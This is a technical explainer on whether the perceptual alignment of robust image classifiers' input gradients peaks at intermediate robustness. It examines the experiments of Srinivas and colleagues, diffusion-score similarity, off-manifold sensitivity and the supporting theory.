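# Does the perceptual alignment of classifier gradients peak at intermediate robustness?

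## What are perceptually aligned gradients, and what does a robustness sweep vary?

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one number for each class. The derivative of one of these numbers with respect to the pixel values is the classifier's input gradient. The gradient has one entry per pixel value, so it can be displayed as a picture of the same shape. An entry is positive if slightly raising that pixel value would raise the output, and negative if it would lower it. An ordinary classifier's gradient looks like static, but the gradient of a classifier trained to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to its input often shows the edges and parts of the object. Gradients that resemble features a person would find relevant in the image are called perceptually aligned gradients.

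Robust classifiers tend to have perceptually aligned gradients. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), a study of attacks that try to recover private training data from a model, again found that more robust models generally gave the attacker gradients with more recognisable structure. Whether more robustness always improves alignment is less settled. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) reported that alignment peaks at an intermediate strength of robust training and then declines, in a regime they called excessive robustness. Any test of that claim depends a good deal on the choice of gradient, the method used to make the classifier robust and the measure of alignment.

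### Which gradient

Just before its final step a classifier holds one unbounded number per class, the logit zⱼ. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₘ exp(zₘ). Training then penalises the classifier by the cross-entropy loss L = −log pᵢ, where i is the correct class. Differentiating one logit gives ∇zⱼ, a picture of what would raise the output for class j. Adding the gradients of all the logits gives Σⱼ ∇zⱼ, which belongs to no class in particular. Differentiating the loss gives

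∇L = Σⱼ pⱼ ∇zⱼ − ∇zᵢ

so the loss gradient is a weighted sum of logit gradients. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, took this as grounds to expect that most observations about one kind of gradient carry over to the other.

That expectation has a gap, because the weights in the formula add up to zero and anything the logits have in common cancels. Adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves the probabilities, accuracy, loss and loss gradient unchanged, but it shifts each logit gradient by ∇g and the sum of the logit gradients over C classes by C∇g. Srinivas and Fleuret showed in 2021 that one can alter the gradients of a standard classifier arbitrarily without changing its loss or accuracy. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites this result as a reason to prefer robust classifiers, whose training depends directly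 on their gradients. That reason holds for the loss gradient, which an attack on the loss follows, but not for the logit gradients, because the loss on attacked images also depends on the logits only through the probabilities, so g cancels again.

The published studies do not all use the same gradient. Kim and colleagues examined gradients of the loss. Srinivas and colleagues used the gradient of the predicted class's logit (its score before the softmax) in some experiments and the gradient of the sum of the logits in others. The shape of the curve relating alignment to robustness may differ between these gradients.

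### What the eye sees

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) compared the loss gradients of standard and robust networks on handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and a reduced version of the large photograph collection ImageNet. For the photographs, they clipped each gradient to within three standard deviations of its mean and rescaled it for display, with no other processing. The standard networks' gradients had no coherent pattern, while the robust networks' gradients followed edges and other relevant features. Tsipras and colleagues called the experiments exploratory. For each dataset and type of attack, they compared a standard network with a robust one trained at a single strength, so the results can show that alignment rises with robust training but not how it changes as robustness increases further.

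The phrase "perceptually aligned gradients" comes from Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* They started from an image, repeatedly followed the gradient towards a chosen class, and examined the resulting image, which became grainy with a standard network but took on the look of the chosen class with a robust one. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, instead applied the term to the input gradient itself, which is the sense used here. They also found that training classifiers to have aligned gradients made them markedly harder to attack.

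Kaur and colleagues also made a very small sweep, training networks with three amounts of random noise (standard deviations of 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00) and comparing the images that each produced. Images from the low setting tended to have features of the target class scattered across the picture, while those from the high setting tended to show one coherent instance. These results don't suggest a decline in alignment, but three settings judged by eye, on images made by many gradient steps, are weak evidence either way. A claim about a peak needs numerical measurements, but *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of the field, warned that claims about the human alignment of robust models rested mostly on visualisations.

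### The settings a sweep can turn

A robustness sweep is a series of models that differ only in how strongly their training favours robustness, and all are measured in the same way. Four training methods let researchers vary this strength.

Adversarial training is the best known. An adversarial example is an image changed so slightly that a person would hardly notice, yet the classifier gets it wrong. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, framed the defence as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

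minimise over θ: E( max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) )

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, E for the average over training images x with labels y, and δ for the perturbation. The training radius ε caps its size. No formula gives the inner maximum for a deep network, so they approximate it by projected gradient descent. The procedure starts at a random point within the allowed region, takes a step that raises the loss, moves back to the nearest allowed point if the step went too far, and repeats. When the cap applies to the largest change in any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm), one step reads

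x′ = Π( x + α · sign(∇L) )

with α the step size and Π the move back into the region. When the cap applies to the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation (the ℓ2 norm), implementations usually step along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length. The outer minimisation then updates θ on the perturbed image as though it were an ordinary training example. Mądry and colleagues restarted the inner search from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. That is decent evidence that the search does its job in the ℓ∞ regions they tried.

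A value of ε means little without its norm and pixel scale. For CIFAR-10, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, Tsipras and colleagues used 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.314 in the ℓ2 norm. Although 4/255 is the smaller number, it allows perturbations with a larger ℓ2 length. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 0.87, nearly three times the ℓ2 limit of 0.314.

Training with Gaussian noise replaces the worst perturbation with a random one:

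minimise over θ: E( L(θ, x + η, y) ), with η drawn from N(0, σ²I)

A sweep over noise-trained networks varies σ, the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel value during training. Training with noise usually prepares a network for randomized smoothing, in which the final classifier averages the network's outputs over many noisy copies of the input. This averaging makes it possible to prove that the prediction stays constant within some ℓ2 distance of the image. Kaur and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a higher σ increases robustness but reduces accuracy. The smoothed classifier's gradient is itself an average of gradients at noisy copies (Kaur and colleagues used 20 to estimate it), and such averaging tends to make a standard network's gradients look cleaner too. Anyone reporting a σ sweep should therefore state whether they measured the network or its smoothed version.

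The remaining two methods leave the training images alone and add a penalty. Gradient-norm regularization charges the network for steep outputs:

L(f(x), y) + λ ‖∇f(x)‖²

where f(x) is the network's output and λ, the penalty strength, sets the price. The smoothness penalty charges it for changes in output under noise:

L(f(x), y) + λ E‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖²

In a sweep of the smoothness penalty, Srinivas and colleagues hold the noise level fixed and vary λ. For small noise, a smoothness penalty of strength λ acts much like a gradient-norm penalty of strength λσ², because f(x + η) − f(x) is roughly the gradient multiplied by η, and the average of its square is roughly σ²‖∇f(x)‖². Agreement between sweeps of these two penalties is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between, say, a penalty and adversarial training. λ = 1 is also a different setting in each sweep.

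### What counts as alignment

Ideally, one would compare a classifier's gradient with that of the Bayes optimal classifier, which outputs the true class probabilities for each input. For a picture, these are the shares of all identical pictures that show a cat, a dog and so on. Nobody has this classifier for photographs, so Srinivas and colleagues use the score in place of its gradient.

The score is the gradient of the log density of the data, ∇ log p(x). The density is high at plausible images and low at implausible ones, and the score, as *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) puts it in an introductory account, points in the direction in which log density rises fastest. An image generator of the kind known as a diffusion model provides an estimate. Such a model contains a denoiser D, a network trained to recover clean images from noisy ones, and Karras, Aittala and colleagues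 (2022), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, give the conversion:

score at noise level s = ( D(x; s) − x ) / s²

The score is the vector from the image to its denoised version, divided by the noise variance. The reference noise level s belongs to the diffusion model and is separate from the σ used to train a classifier. A higher s makes the reference picture coarser, because the best possible denoised image moves toward the dataset average as noise increases.

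Even in theory, the score of class i is an inexact stand-in for the gradient of the Bayes optimal classifier's log probability for that class. If all classes are equally common, the gradient equals the score of class i minus a probability-weighted average of the scores of all classes.

Score similarity is any stated measure of how closely the input gradient resembles the score. One option is to treat both as long lists of numbers and take the cosine of the angle between them. Srinivas and colleagues chose LPIPS, a distance that Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) built in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* to mimic human judgements of similarity. It passes both images through a trained network, scales the activations at each position to unit length, weights the channels, takes the squared difference, averages over positions and sums over layers. Low values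 mean similar images, so plots often show 1 minus LPIPS. Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 judgements on 64×64 patches of photographs, mostly by asking people which of two distorted patches was closer to an original. Features from off-the-shelf classification networks agreed with people about 67 to 69% of the time, against 63 to 64% for older pixel-based measures and 73.9% for people with one another. That is good performance on blurred, noisy or recoloured photographs, but a gradient map has signed values and no natural brightness, so someone has to rescale it before using LPIPS to compare it as a picture.

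A different approach does without a target picture. Natural images occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel arrays, and many researchers assume that they lie near a surface of far lower dimension, the data manifold. The tangent space at an image is the set of directions along that surface, the small changes that leave a natural image looking natural. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, estimate it with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to k numbers and rebuilds it, and then ask how much of a gradient v lies along the surface:

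tangent fraction = ‖projection of v onto the tangent space‖ / ‖v‖

The result runs from 0 to 1, but even a random vector scores above 0. In d dimensions, a random vector's squared length is spread evenly over all directions on average, so a k-dimensional tangent space contains about k/d of it, and the expected result is about √(k/d). Bordt and colleagues built a version of MNIST with a fully known surface, where k = 10 and d = 1,024, so the random baseline is about 0.1. A standard network's gradients averaged 0.31 and an adversarially trained network's averaged 0.68. Measured by squared length, more than half of the robust network's gradient still pointed off the surface.

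The baseline depends on the dataset. Their CIFAR-10 autoencoder used k = 144, and the images have 3,072 dimensions, so the baseline is near 0.22. A raw fraction of 0.3 would therefore be about 1.4 times chance on CIFAR-10, compared with three times chance on the digits.

People seem to notice differences in this fraction. Bordt and colleagues showed participants two gradient-based maps of the same digit and asked which was more structured. In 600 presentations, participants chose the map with the larger fraction 315 times and the other map 143 times. But a high fraction doesn't guarantee that a map is meaningful, because a vector drawn at random from the tangent space has a fraction of exactly 1 and no connection with the classifier.

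### The question in its exact form

Does alignment rise to an interior peak and then fall as ε, σ or λ grows, with everything else held fixed? An interior peak is a maximum inside the tested range with reliably lower values on both sides. A curve that is still rising at its last setting, or only flattens, has no interior peak.

When λ is large enough, a constant output minimises the training objective. A constant classifier has a gradient of zero, which can't resemble any image, so a loss of alignment there would be unsurprising. A fall in alignment that begins while the classifier still works would be more interesting, since it could mean that training had made the model less sensitive to real image content than the Bayes optimal classifier is. It could also mean that the optimisation had started to fail, or that the gradient had moved away from one particular reference picture without becoming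 less meaningful to a person.

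## Which experiment reported a peak at intermediate robustness, and what did it measure?

Srinivas and colleagues trained the same network design several times, each time training more strongly for robustness, to see how its gradients changed. They recorded each network's accuracy, how much its output changed under perturbations along and away from the data manifold, and how closely its input gradients resembled a diffusion model's score. They released the work in May 2023, presented it as a spotlight poster at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference later that year, and revised it in March 2024. The revision adds adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and some further checks, both of which affect how strongly the evidence supports a peak.

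### The networks on CIFAR-10

Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10. Srinivas and colleagues trained a ResNet18, a common 18-layer network, for 200 passes through the data. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, started at 0.025 and dropped by a factor of ten after 150 passes and again after 175. They used four training objectives: the gradient-norm penalty, the smoothness penalty, the noise training used for randomized smoothing, and adversarial training with an ℓ2 radius. Their main curves cover three of these, and each shows the average and spread over ten networks that differ only in random seed, which fixes such things as the starting parameters.

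The agreement between objectives is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the CIFAR-10 results in the May 2023 version came from closely related methods, the two penalties and noise training. The two penalties nearly coincide for small noise, and Srinivas and colleagues cite a result that gradient-norm regularization is equivalent to noise training in the limit of infinitely many noise samples. These three methods would probably produce similar curves even if methods outside that family did not. Adversarial training is a better check because it searches for the worst direction instead of averaging over random ones. The revision's pictures of gradients from adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks show the same progression, from noise at low strength to recognisable structure at intermediate strength to a loss of structure at the highest strength.

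The two penalty sweeps also changed something besides λ. At large λ, Srinivas and colleagues reduced the learning rate in proportion to the increase in λ. One training step moves the parameters by

−(learning rate) × ( ∇θ L + λ ∇θ R )

where L is the classification loss, R is the penalty and ∇θ is the derivative with respect to the parameters. Suppose λ rises tenfold and the learning rate falls tenfold. Each step then does as much as before to reduce the penalty, but only a tenth as much to reduce the classification loss. The adjustment is sensible, because a large penalty at the original learning rate could easily make training unstable. But the number of passes stayed at 200, so the most heavily penalised networks also had less effective training on the task itself. That can't be the whole explanation of the decline. They describe no such adjustment for noise training, and the same rise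 and fall appeared there.

### Which gradient they compared with which score

The experiment measured score similarity as 1 minus the LPIPS distance between the input gradient and the score, using a version of LPIPS built on AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012.

On CIFAR-10, Srinivas and colleagues used an unconditional diffusion model, which had learned to denoise images without being given their class. Because its score isn't specific to any class, they compared it with the sum of the gradients of all ten logits. On ImageNet-64x64, a copy of ImageNet shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, they used a conditional diffusion model, which also received a class label, and compared its score with the gradient of only the predicted class's logit.

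They justify comparing gradients with scores by appeal to an energy-based view of classifiers, which treats exp(zⱼ) as proportional to the joint density of an image and class j. Taking that view literally gives

∇ log p(x | j) = ∇zⱼ

∇ log p(x) = Σⱼ pⱼ ∇zⱼ

The first formula matches the ImageNet-64x64 comparison. The second doesn't quite match the CIFAR-10 comparison, which uses a plain sum of the ten log    gradients, because the formula weights each gradient by its class's probability. If a network assigns 99% probability to "frog", the formula gives nearly all the weight to the frog logit, while the plain sum gives nine-tenths of the weight to the other classes. The plain sum is also the gradient most affected by a function added to every logit, and neither noise training nor adversarial training constrains such a function.

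The March 2024 revision partly addresses this concern. It includes a second set of similarity curves made with a conditional diffusion model, and the paper's rule for such models is to use the predicted class's logit. This changes both the gradient and the reference score, so either change could cause a difference between the two sets of curves.

The reference noise level also differed, at 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on ImageNet-64x64. Because the gradient, image size and noise level all differed, a similarity of 0.4 on one dataset has no fixed relation to 0.4 on the other, so one can compare where the curves turn but not how high they go. A similarity of 1 is not the natural target either. Srinivas and colleagues point out that the score describes the entire image, while the gradients of robust classifiers often concentrate on the parts that distinguish classes.

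### How they measured sensitivity on and off the manifold

Srinivas and colleagues propose that robust networks have aligned gradients because they ignore changes that lead away from natural images more than they ignore changes between natural images. To test this on CIFAR-10, they had to estimate the tangent space at each image.

Their autoencoder compressed each image to 128 numbers. Nudging one of the 128 numbers changes the rebuilt image slightly, and that change is a direction along the estimated surface. Doing this for all 128 gives a matrix J with 128 columns, and the projection onto the tangent space is

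P = J (JᵀJ)⁻¹ Jᵀ

Next they drew a random noise vector u. Its projection Pu is on-manifold noise, and the remainder u − Pu is off-manifold noise. They added a perturbation of fixed size, about 10% of the input, in one kind of direction or the other, and recorded the change in the output:

sensitivity = ‖ f(x) − f(x + u) ‖₁

‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes over all classes. If f gives probabilities, this sum lies between 0 (no change) and 2 (all the probability moves to other classes). Higher values mean less robustness. The choice of 10% is arbitrary, and the revision also plots the sensitivities for perturbations of several Euclidean lengths.

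Fixing the size of the noise matters because off-manifold noise would otherwise have a large advantage from size alone. Only 128 of the 3,072 dimensions are on-manifold, so the off-manifold part of an ordinary noise vector has about 23 times the squared length of the on-manifold part. Bordt and colleagues also note that random noise is, with high probability, orthogonal to the image manifold.

Rescaling also makes the comparison easier to pass than it sounds. Take a single output with gradient v, let a be the length of the part of v inside the tangent space and b the length of the part outside it, and assume that the perturbation is small enough for the output to change in proportion to it. A random perturbation of length r then produces these mean squared changes:

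on-manifold: r²a² / k

off-manifold: r²b² / (d − k)

The on-manifold and off-manifold curves cross when a² / (a² + b²) = k/d, or equivalently when the tangent fraction equals √(k/d). This is the value expected of a random vector, about 0.20 for k = 128 and d = 3,072. So when the off-manifold curve drops below the on-manifold curve, the gradient has only become more tangential than a random vector would be on average. At the crossing, about 96% of the gradient's squared length still comes from directions off the estimated surface.

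The formal definition in the same work compares the response to the off-manifold part of a noise vector with the response to the whole vector, without rescaling. Under that definition, a network is more robust off the manifold than on it only when b is smaller than a, which requires a tangent fraction above 0.71. The adversarially trained digit network that Bordt and colleagues measured, at 0.68, would narrowly miss that threshold but easily pass the rescaled comparison's threshold of 0.20. Neither threshold applies exactly to the published curves, because a 10% perturbation isn't tiny, but they are far enough apart that the choice of definition matters when someone reports that a network "is off-manifold robust".

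The autoencoder also adds some uncertainty. A network that rebuilds a photograph from 128 numbers will probably lose some fine texture, and any real texture it loses counts as off-manifold. Earlier work by Bordt and colleagues offers some reassurance. They estimated manifolds with autoencoders on five datasets, including CIFAR-10, chest X-rays and retinal images. When they split feature attributions (maps of which pixels affected the network's output, such as gradients) into two parts, the tangent part looked meaningful and the orthogonal part looked like random noise. They describe this evidence as qualitative.

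### The curves, from weak to strong training

At the weak end of the CIFAR-10 sweeps, networks responded more to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise. By the calculation above, their gradients would be even less tangential than a random vector. This is a little odd because the standard digit network in the earlier work by Bordt and colleagues scored about three times chance. The datasets differ, and the surface was known exactly for the digits but had to be estimated for CIFAR-10. The larger perturbations may also contribute.

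As training became more robust, off-manifold sensitivity fell, and Srinivas and colleagues describe the fall as monotonic. On-manifold sensitivity stayed roughly constant over the same range, so the two curves crossed. Score similarity gradually rose.

At higher strengths, on-manifold sensitivity also began to fall, and accuracy fell steeply with it. Srinivas and colleagues had predicted that the two would fall together. A classifier must respond to some differences between natural images to sort them, so a network that stops responding should have a higher training loss and do worse on new images. Score similarity peaked at an intermediate strength and then declined. All three objectives in the main curves followed this sequence.

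Their account mentions only one crossing of the sensitivity curves. A second crossing at the strong end would mean that the most robust networks had lost the property that is supposed to produce aligned gradients. This is hard to judge from curves on an ordinary scale, because both sensitivities approach zero as a network approaches a constant output, so the gap between them closes whether or not their ratio changes. Plotting the ratio would distinguish the two cases.

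According to the abstract, off-manifold robustness "correlates well with perceptual alignment". The curves fit this claim up to the peak, where both rise. Past the peak, off-manifold robustness keeps increasing while score similarity drops, so the correlation there is negative. The claim could still hold if it is about relative robustness (off-manifold compared with on-manifold), but that again depends on the ratio.

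Srinivas and colleagues used ten seeds per setting, so one lucky training run is unlikely to have created the peak. But they present the result as curves and describe the rise and then the fall. The text doesn't give the size of the drop or a statistical test of it. The spread over seeds also captures only the variation from retraining, not the effect of the diffusion model, reference noise level or similarity measure, which were the same for all ten networks.

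They describe the networks near the peak as accurate and those at the far end as inaccurate, which leaves open whether score similarity began to fall before, with, or after accuracy. If similarity fell first, networks that still classified well would already have lost some alignment, but if accuracy fell first, the loss of alignment would be harder to tell apart from a general failure of the network.

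Srinivas and colleagues also show the gradients next to the original images and their scores. To them, gradients from the two ends of the sweep don't look aligned, while those from around the peak resemble the score. The pictures are a useful check that LPIPS was measuring a visible difference, but they weren't part of a rating experiment, so the judgement is the researchers' own.

### ImageNet and the digits

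The other datasets provide much less evidence about a peak, and one of them provides none.

| Dataset | Robust training | Gradient and reference score | Course of score similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Three objectives in the main curves | Sum of all logits; unconditional score at noise level 0.5 | Rises, peaks, falls |
| ImageNet-64x64 | Adversarial training | Predicted class's logit; conditional score at noise level 1.2 | Rises, then falls |
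| ImageNet, full size | Adversarial training, pre-trained networks | Predicted class's logit; score from a copy shrunk to 64 by 64 | Rises |
| MNIST with a distractor | One standard and one adversarially trained network | No comparison with a score | No sweep |

ImageNet-64x64 is the more informative of the two larger collections. Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on it for 90 passes, with batches of 4,096 images and a learning rate that started at 0.1 and was reduced after 30 and 60 passes. At radii large enough for the networks to count as excessively robust, both accuracy and score similarity declined. Because this experiment used different images, a different gradient, a different diffusion model, and adversarial training instead of a penalty, it is good evidence that the decline isn't specific to CIFAR-10. However, the ten seeds were for the CIFAR-10 curves, so it is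 harder to say how much the ImageNet-64x64 curve would change if someone retrained the networks.

The attack used in that training took three steps of length 2ε/3, so it could move a total distance of 2ε, enough to cross the entire allowed region. But the step length grows with ε, and three long steps explore a large region more crudely than three short steps explore a small one. Training at the largest values of ε therefore allowed larger perturbations but quite possibly searched them less thoroughly.

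For full-size ImageNet, they used robust ResNet18 networks that Salman and colleagues published in 2020. Score similarity rose with robustness and did not fall. This is not evidence for or against a peak, because they trained no excessively robust networks on full-size ImageNet and the sweep may stop too early to show one. The reference score is also weaker here. They had no diffusion model for the full images, so they estimated the score after shrinking each image to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail before the comparison.

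In the digit experiment, Srinivas and colleagues separate the signal in an image, the part that carries information about the class, from the distractor, the part that carries none. In a photograph of a cat, the signal might be the animal and the distractor the room behind it. The autoencoder can't make this distinction, because a change of background can also lead to another natural image. To control exactly which part is signal and which is distractor, they built images of 56 by 28 pixels, each with a handwritten digit and a letter "A" placed at random above or below it. The letter is always the same and gives the network no information about the digit.

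They trained two ResNet18 networks on these images for nine passes, one standard and one adversarially trained with an ℓ2 radius chosen at random from 1, 4 and 8. They then added noise to either the digit or the letter. Both networks tolerated noise on the letter better than noise on the digit, but the difference was much greater for the robust network. They also describe the robust network's gradients as perceptually aligned. These results support their view that robust training makes a network ignore irrelevant content, but comparing two networks can't show whether alignment peaks at intermediate robustness.

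### Weak, Bayes-aligned and excessive robustness

From the CIFAR-10 curves, Srinivas and colleagues divide robust training into three regimes.

In weakly robust networks, off-manifold sensitivity decreases slowly but remains above on-manifold sensitivity. These networks are accurate, but their gradients are not perceptually aligned.

Bayes-aligned robustness begins when a network becomes less sensitive off the manifold than on it. Networks with this kind of robustness remain accurate, and they are the ones with perceptually aligned gradients. The name comes from a theoretical result in the same work, that a Bayes optimal classifier is more robust off the manifold than on it.

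Excessively robust networks have also become insensitive to on-manifold perturbations through training, which often comes with a sharp drop in accuracy. Their gradients no longer resemble the score.

The boundary between weak and Bayes-aligned robustness is well-defined as the point where two curves cross, although its position depends on how the noise is scaled. The boundary between Bayes-aligned and excessive robustness has no such point. On-manifold sensitivity and accuracy start to fall together, but no threshold defines how much of a fall is excessive. Two researchers with the same curves could put this boundary at different strengths, and could assign a network with slightly reduced accuracy and near-maximal score similarity to either regime.

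These definitions don't refer to the peak in score similarity. This is a strength, because it makes the peak's position in the middle regime a finding, which might not hold on another dataset.

The measurements don't fully justify the names "excessive" and "Bayes-aligned". Srinivas and colleagues argue that training should not make a network more robust than the Bayes optimal classifier. They therefore suggest rethinking standard robustness objectives and benchmarks, which don't distinguish robustness on the manifold from robustness off it. But nobody knows how sensitive the Bayes optimal classifier for CIFAR-10 is, so they could not check whether a given network was more robust than it. They observed only a loss of accuracy. Because no classifier is more accurate than the Bayes optimal one, a steep loss shows that a network has moved away from it, but becoming too insensitive to real image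 content is only one of many ways that could happen. Similarly, a network could pass the sensitivity comparison for "Bayes-aligned" and resemble a diffusion model's score while still differing a good deal from the Bayes optimal classifier.

### Stated limitations and the case for replication

Srinivas and colleagues name two limitations. They have no rigorous explanation of why robust training produces off-manifold robustness, although they suspect one is possible under simplifying assumptions about the networks. Also, the score only approximates the gradient of the Bayes optimal classifier. If the approximation is better at some strengths of robust training than at others, that difference could account for part of the curve's shape, possibly including the peak.

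The group that proposed the regimes retrained the CIFAR-10 networks with ten seeds, used several objectives, found a decline on a second dataset and, in the revision, added another diffusion model and other perturbation sizes. All of these repetitions come from that one group, and they rely mainly on LPIPS and on diffusion models from the collection that Karras and colleagues published.

A direct replication would train a new sweep over ε on at least one of the two datasets that showed a decline, compare the gradients with a diffusion score, and report the values at every radius with their spread over seeds. It would need several radii between the best score similarity and the collapse of accuracy to show which declines first. Keeping the learning rate fixed, or training every network until its loss stops improving, would remove the confound in the penalty sweeps. Extending the full-size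 ImageNet sweep to larger radii would take more compute, but it would test whether a peak appears on the one photograph dataset where score similarity has so far only risen.

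## Why would alignment rise with robustness, and does the same theory predict the fall?

Srinivas and colleagues proposed a theory of why robust networks have aligned gradients. They prove that if a network's output barely changes when the input moves off the data manifold, its gradients lie mostly along the manifold. They then argue that the Bayes optimal classifier has such gradients and that ordinary robust training pushes networks towards them. The theory gives a good reason why alignment rises, but a small linear model shows that it doesn't predict the later fall they observed.

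### Off-manifold robustness and the direction of the gradient

Let v be the gradient of one output f at an image x, P the projection onto the tangent space at x, and u Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each pixel value. If the noise is small, it changes the output by about vᵀu. The mean square of this change is σ²‖v‖², as with the smoothness penalty.

Now keep only the off-manifold part of the noise, u − Pu. Because P is symmetric, vᵀ(u − Pu) equals (v − Pv)ᵀu, and the mean squared change is σ²‖v − Pv‖². Dividing this by the previous result gives

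(response to off-manifold part) / (response to all the noise) = ‖v − Pv‖² / ‖v‖² = 1 − (tangent fraction)²

The left side is how Srinivas and colleagues define relative off-manifold robustness, where smaller values mean greater robustness. The right side is the squared share of the gradient that lies off the manifold. The two sides become equal as σ goes to zero.

A classifier that is more robust off the manifold than on it could still have almost half of its gradient's squared length pointing off the manifold, because this only requires a ratio below one half. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026), which uses robust networks to define distances between images, therefore overstates this result when it cites it as showing that such a classifier's gradients must lie approximately in the tangent space.

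The result is also an identity, so it can't explain why training makes either side small. Because both sides are ratios, halving a network's response to every input change leaves them unchanged. Srinivas and colleagues describe excessively robust networks as insensitive to on-manifold changes, but that alone wouldn't make alignment fall, because a gradient can become much shorter without changing direction.

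At larger noise levels, the shape of the manifold matters too. Srinivas and colleagues note that a strongly curved surface can bend back, so that a step off it lands near another part of it. For attacks of radius ε, *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* (2022) gives a related upper bound on a classifier's adversarial risk. The bound is the sum of the ordinary risk, the risk from perturbations normal to the manifold, the risk from perturbations within it at radius 2ε, and one further term. It holds only below a radius that depends on the manifold. The split into on-manifold and off-manifold parts is therefore least reliable at large training radii, where the fall appears.

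### The gradient of the Bayes optimal classifier

If all images lay exactly on a thin surface, the ideal classifier's class probabilities would be undefined everywhere else, and so would any gradient pointing off the surface. Srinivas and colleagues avoid this by adding a little noise to the data, as a diffusion model does, so that every class has a positive density everywhere.

Let πᵢ be the share of all images that belong to class i. Bayes' rule gives

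log p(i | x) = log πᵢ + log p(x | i) − log Σⱼ πⱼ p(x | j)

Differentiate with respect to x. The term log πᵢ is constant and drops out. The next term gives the class score sᵢ = ∇ log p(x | i). For the last term, use ∇p = p ∇ log p, which turns it into an average of the class scores weighted by the class probabilities. The result is

∇ log p(i | x) = sᵢ − Σⱼ p(j | x) sⱼ

With only two classes, it simplifies to

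∇ log p(1 | x) = p(2 | x) · (s₁ − s₂)

The gradient's direction comes from the difference between the two scores, so anything the classes have in common cancels. Its length depends on how uncertain the class is. For a picture that is certainly a cat, p(2 | x) is close to zero, and the gradient usually is too.

### Signal, distractor and a hypothesis about perception

Srinivas and colleagues use this cancellation to narrow the claim about where aligned gradients lie. They separate the signal from the distractor with a mask of ones and zeros that selects the signal pixels. The mask should select as few pixels as possible while leaving a distractor whose distribution is the same for every class. The signal manifold is the surface on which the signals lie.

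Each class score then has a signal part and a distractor part. The distractor part is the same vector d(x) for all classes. Since the probabilities add up to one, its contribution to the Bayes gradient is

d(x) − Σⱼ p(j | x) d(x) = 0

Only the signal part remains. This leads to the hypothesis that a classifier's gradients are perceptually aligned if and only if they lie on the signal manifold. Such gradients would highlight only the parts of an image that distinguish classes.

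The authors admit that many datasets have no useful split of this kind. In ordinary MNIST the whole digit is informative, so there is no distractor. In a large and varied collection, the background is often correlated with the class. Their example is a dataset that mixes ordinary photographs with pictures of deep space, where no set of pixels is independent of the label.

Requiring a gradient to lie on the signal manifold also only weakly constrains its direction. A gradient can lie entirely within the informative directions and still weight them wrongly, for example by giving weight to an animal's outline but none to its fur. Such a gradient would satisfy the hypothesis but differ considerably from the Bayes gradient.

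The theory also doesn't match the experiments, because the cancellation happens in the gradient of a log probability, while Srinivas and colleagues measured the gradients of the logits. Suppose a classifier's logits are log πⱼ + log p(x | j). Its probabilities are then Bayes optimal, but the gradient of each logit is the full class score, including the distractor. By their hypothesis, a Bayes optimal classifier could therefore have logit gradients that aren't perceptually aligned.

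Their proof also treats the class scores as tangent to the data manifold "by definition", which is not justified once noise has spread the data. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022) proved in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* that, just off the manifold, the score points straight back towards it as the noise level goes to zero, so the tangent part becomes negligible beside the normal part. They used this to estimate dimensions from the scores of trained diffusion models, and got 11 and 51 for spheres of 10 and 50 dimensions in a 100-dimensional space, so the effect also appears in real networks.

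For data on a flat surface, *Diffusion Model for Manifold Data* (2026) gives the orthogonal part of the score as

−(I − AAᵀ)x / h

where AAᵀ projects onto the surface and h is the variance of the added noise. At a point on the surface this is zero, and the score is tangent, as the proof requires. At any fixed distance from the surface it grows without limit as h shrinks.

The conclusion that the Bayes gradient is tangent to the data surface is more likely to be right than its proof, but it depends on the classes lying on a common surface. If all classes share one flat surface, the orthogonal term is the same for each and cancels, as the distractor does. If cats and dogs lie on separate parallel surfaces, the terms differ, and the cat gradient points partly from the dog surface to the cat surface, so it is not tangent to either.

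### Why a uniform penalty would remove off-manifold gradient first

Robust training treats all directions alike. A gradient-norm penalty charges the same for a unit of gradient along the manifold as for a unit off it, so it isn't obvious that training should favour one over the other. The answer Srinivas and colleagues give starts from Pythagoras' theorem. The two parts of the gradient are at right angles, so the training objective becomes

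L + λ‖Pv‖² + λ‖v − Pv‖²

The classification loss L depends only on the network's outputs at the training images, which lie on the manifold. Reducing the off-manifold gradient lowers the penalty and, in principle, does not change L, whereas reducing the on-manifold gradient makes those images harder to tell apart and eventually raises L. As λ grows from zero, training should therefore remove the off-manifold part first and start to shrink the on-manifold part only when the penalty is strong enough to outweigh the loss of accuracy.

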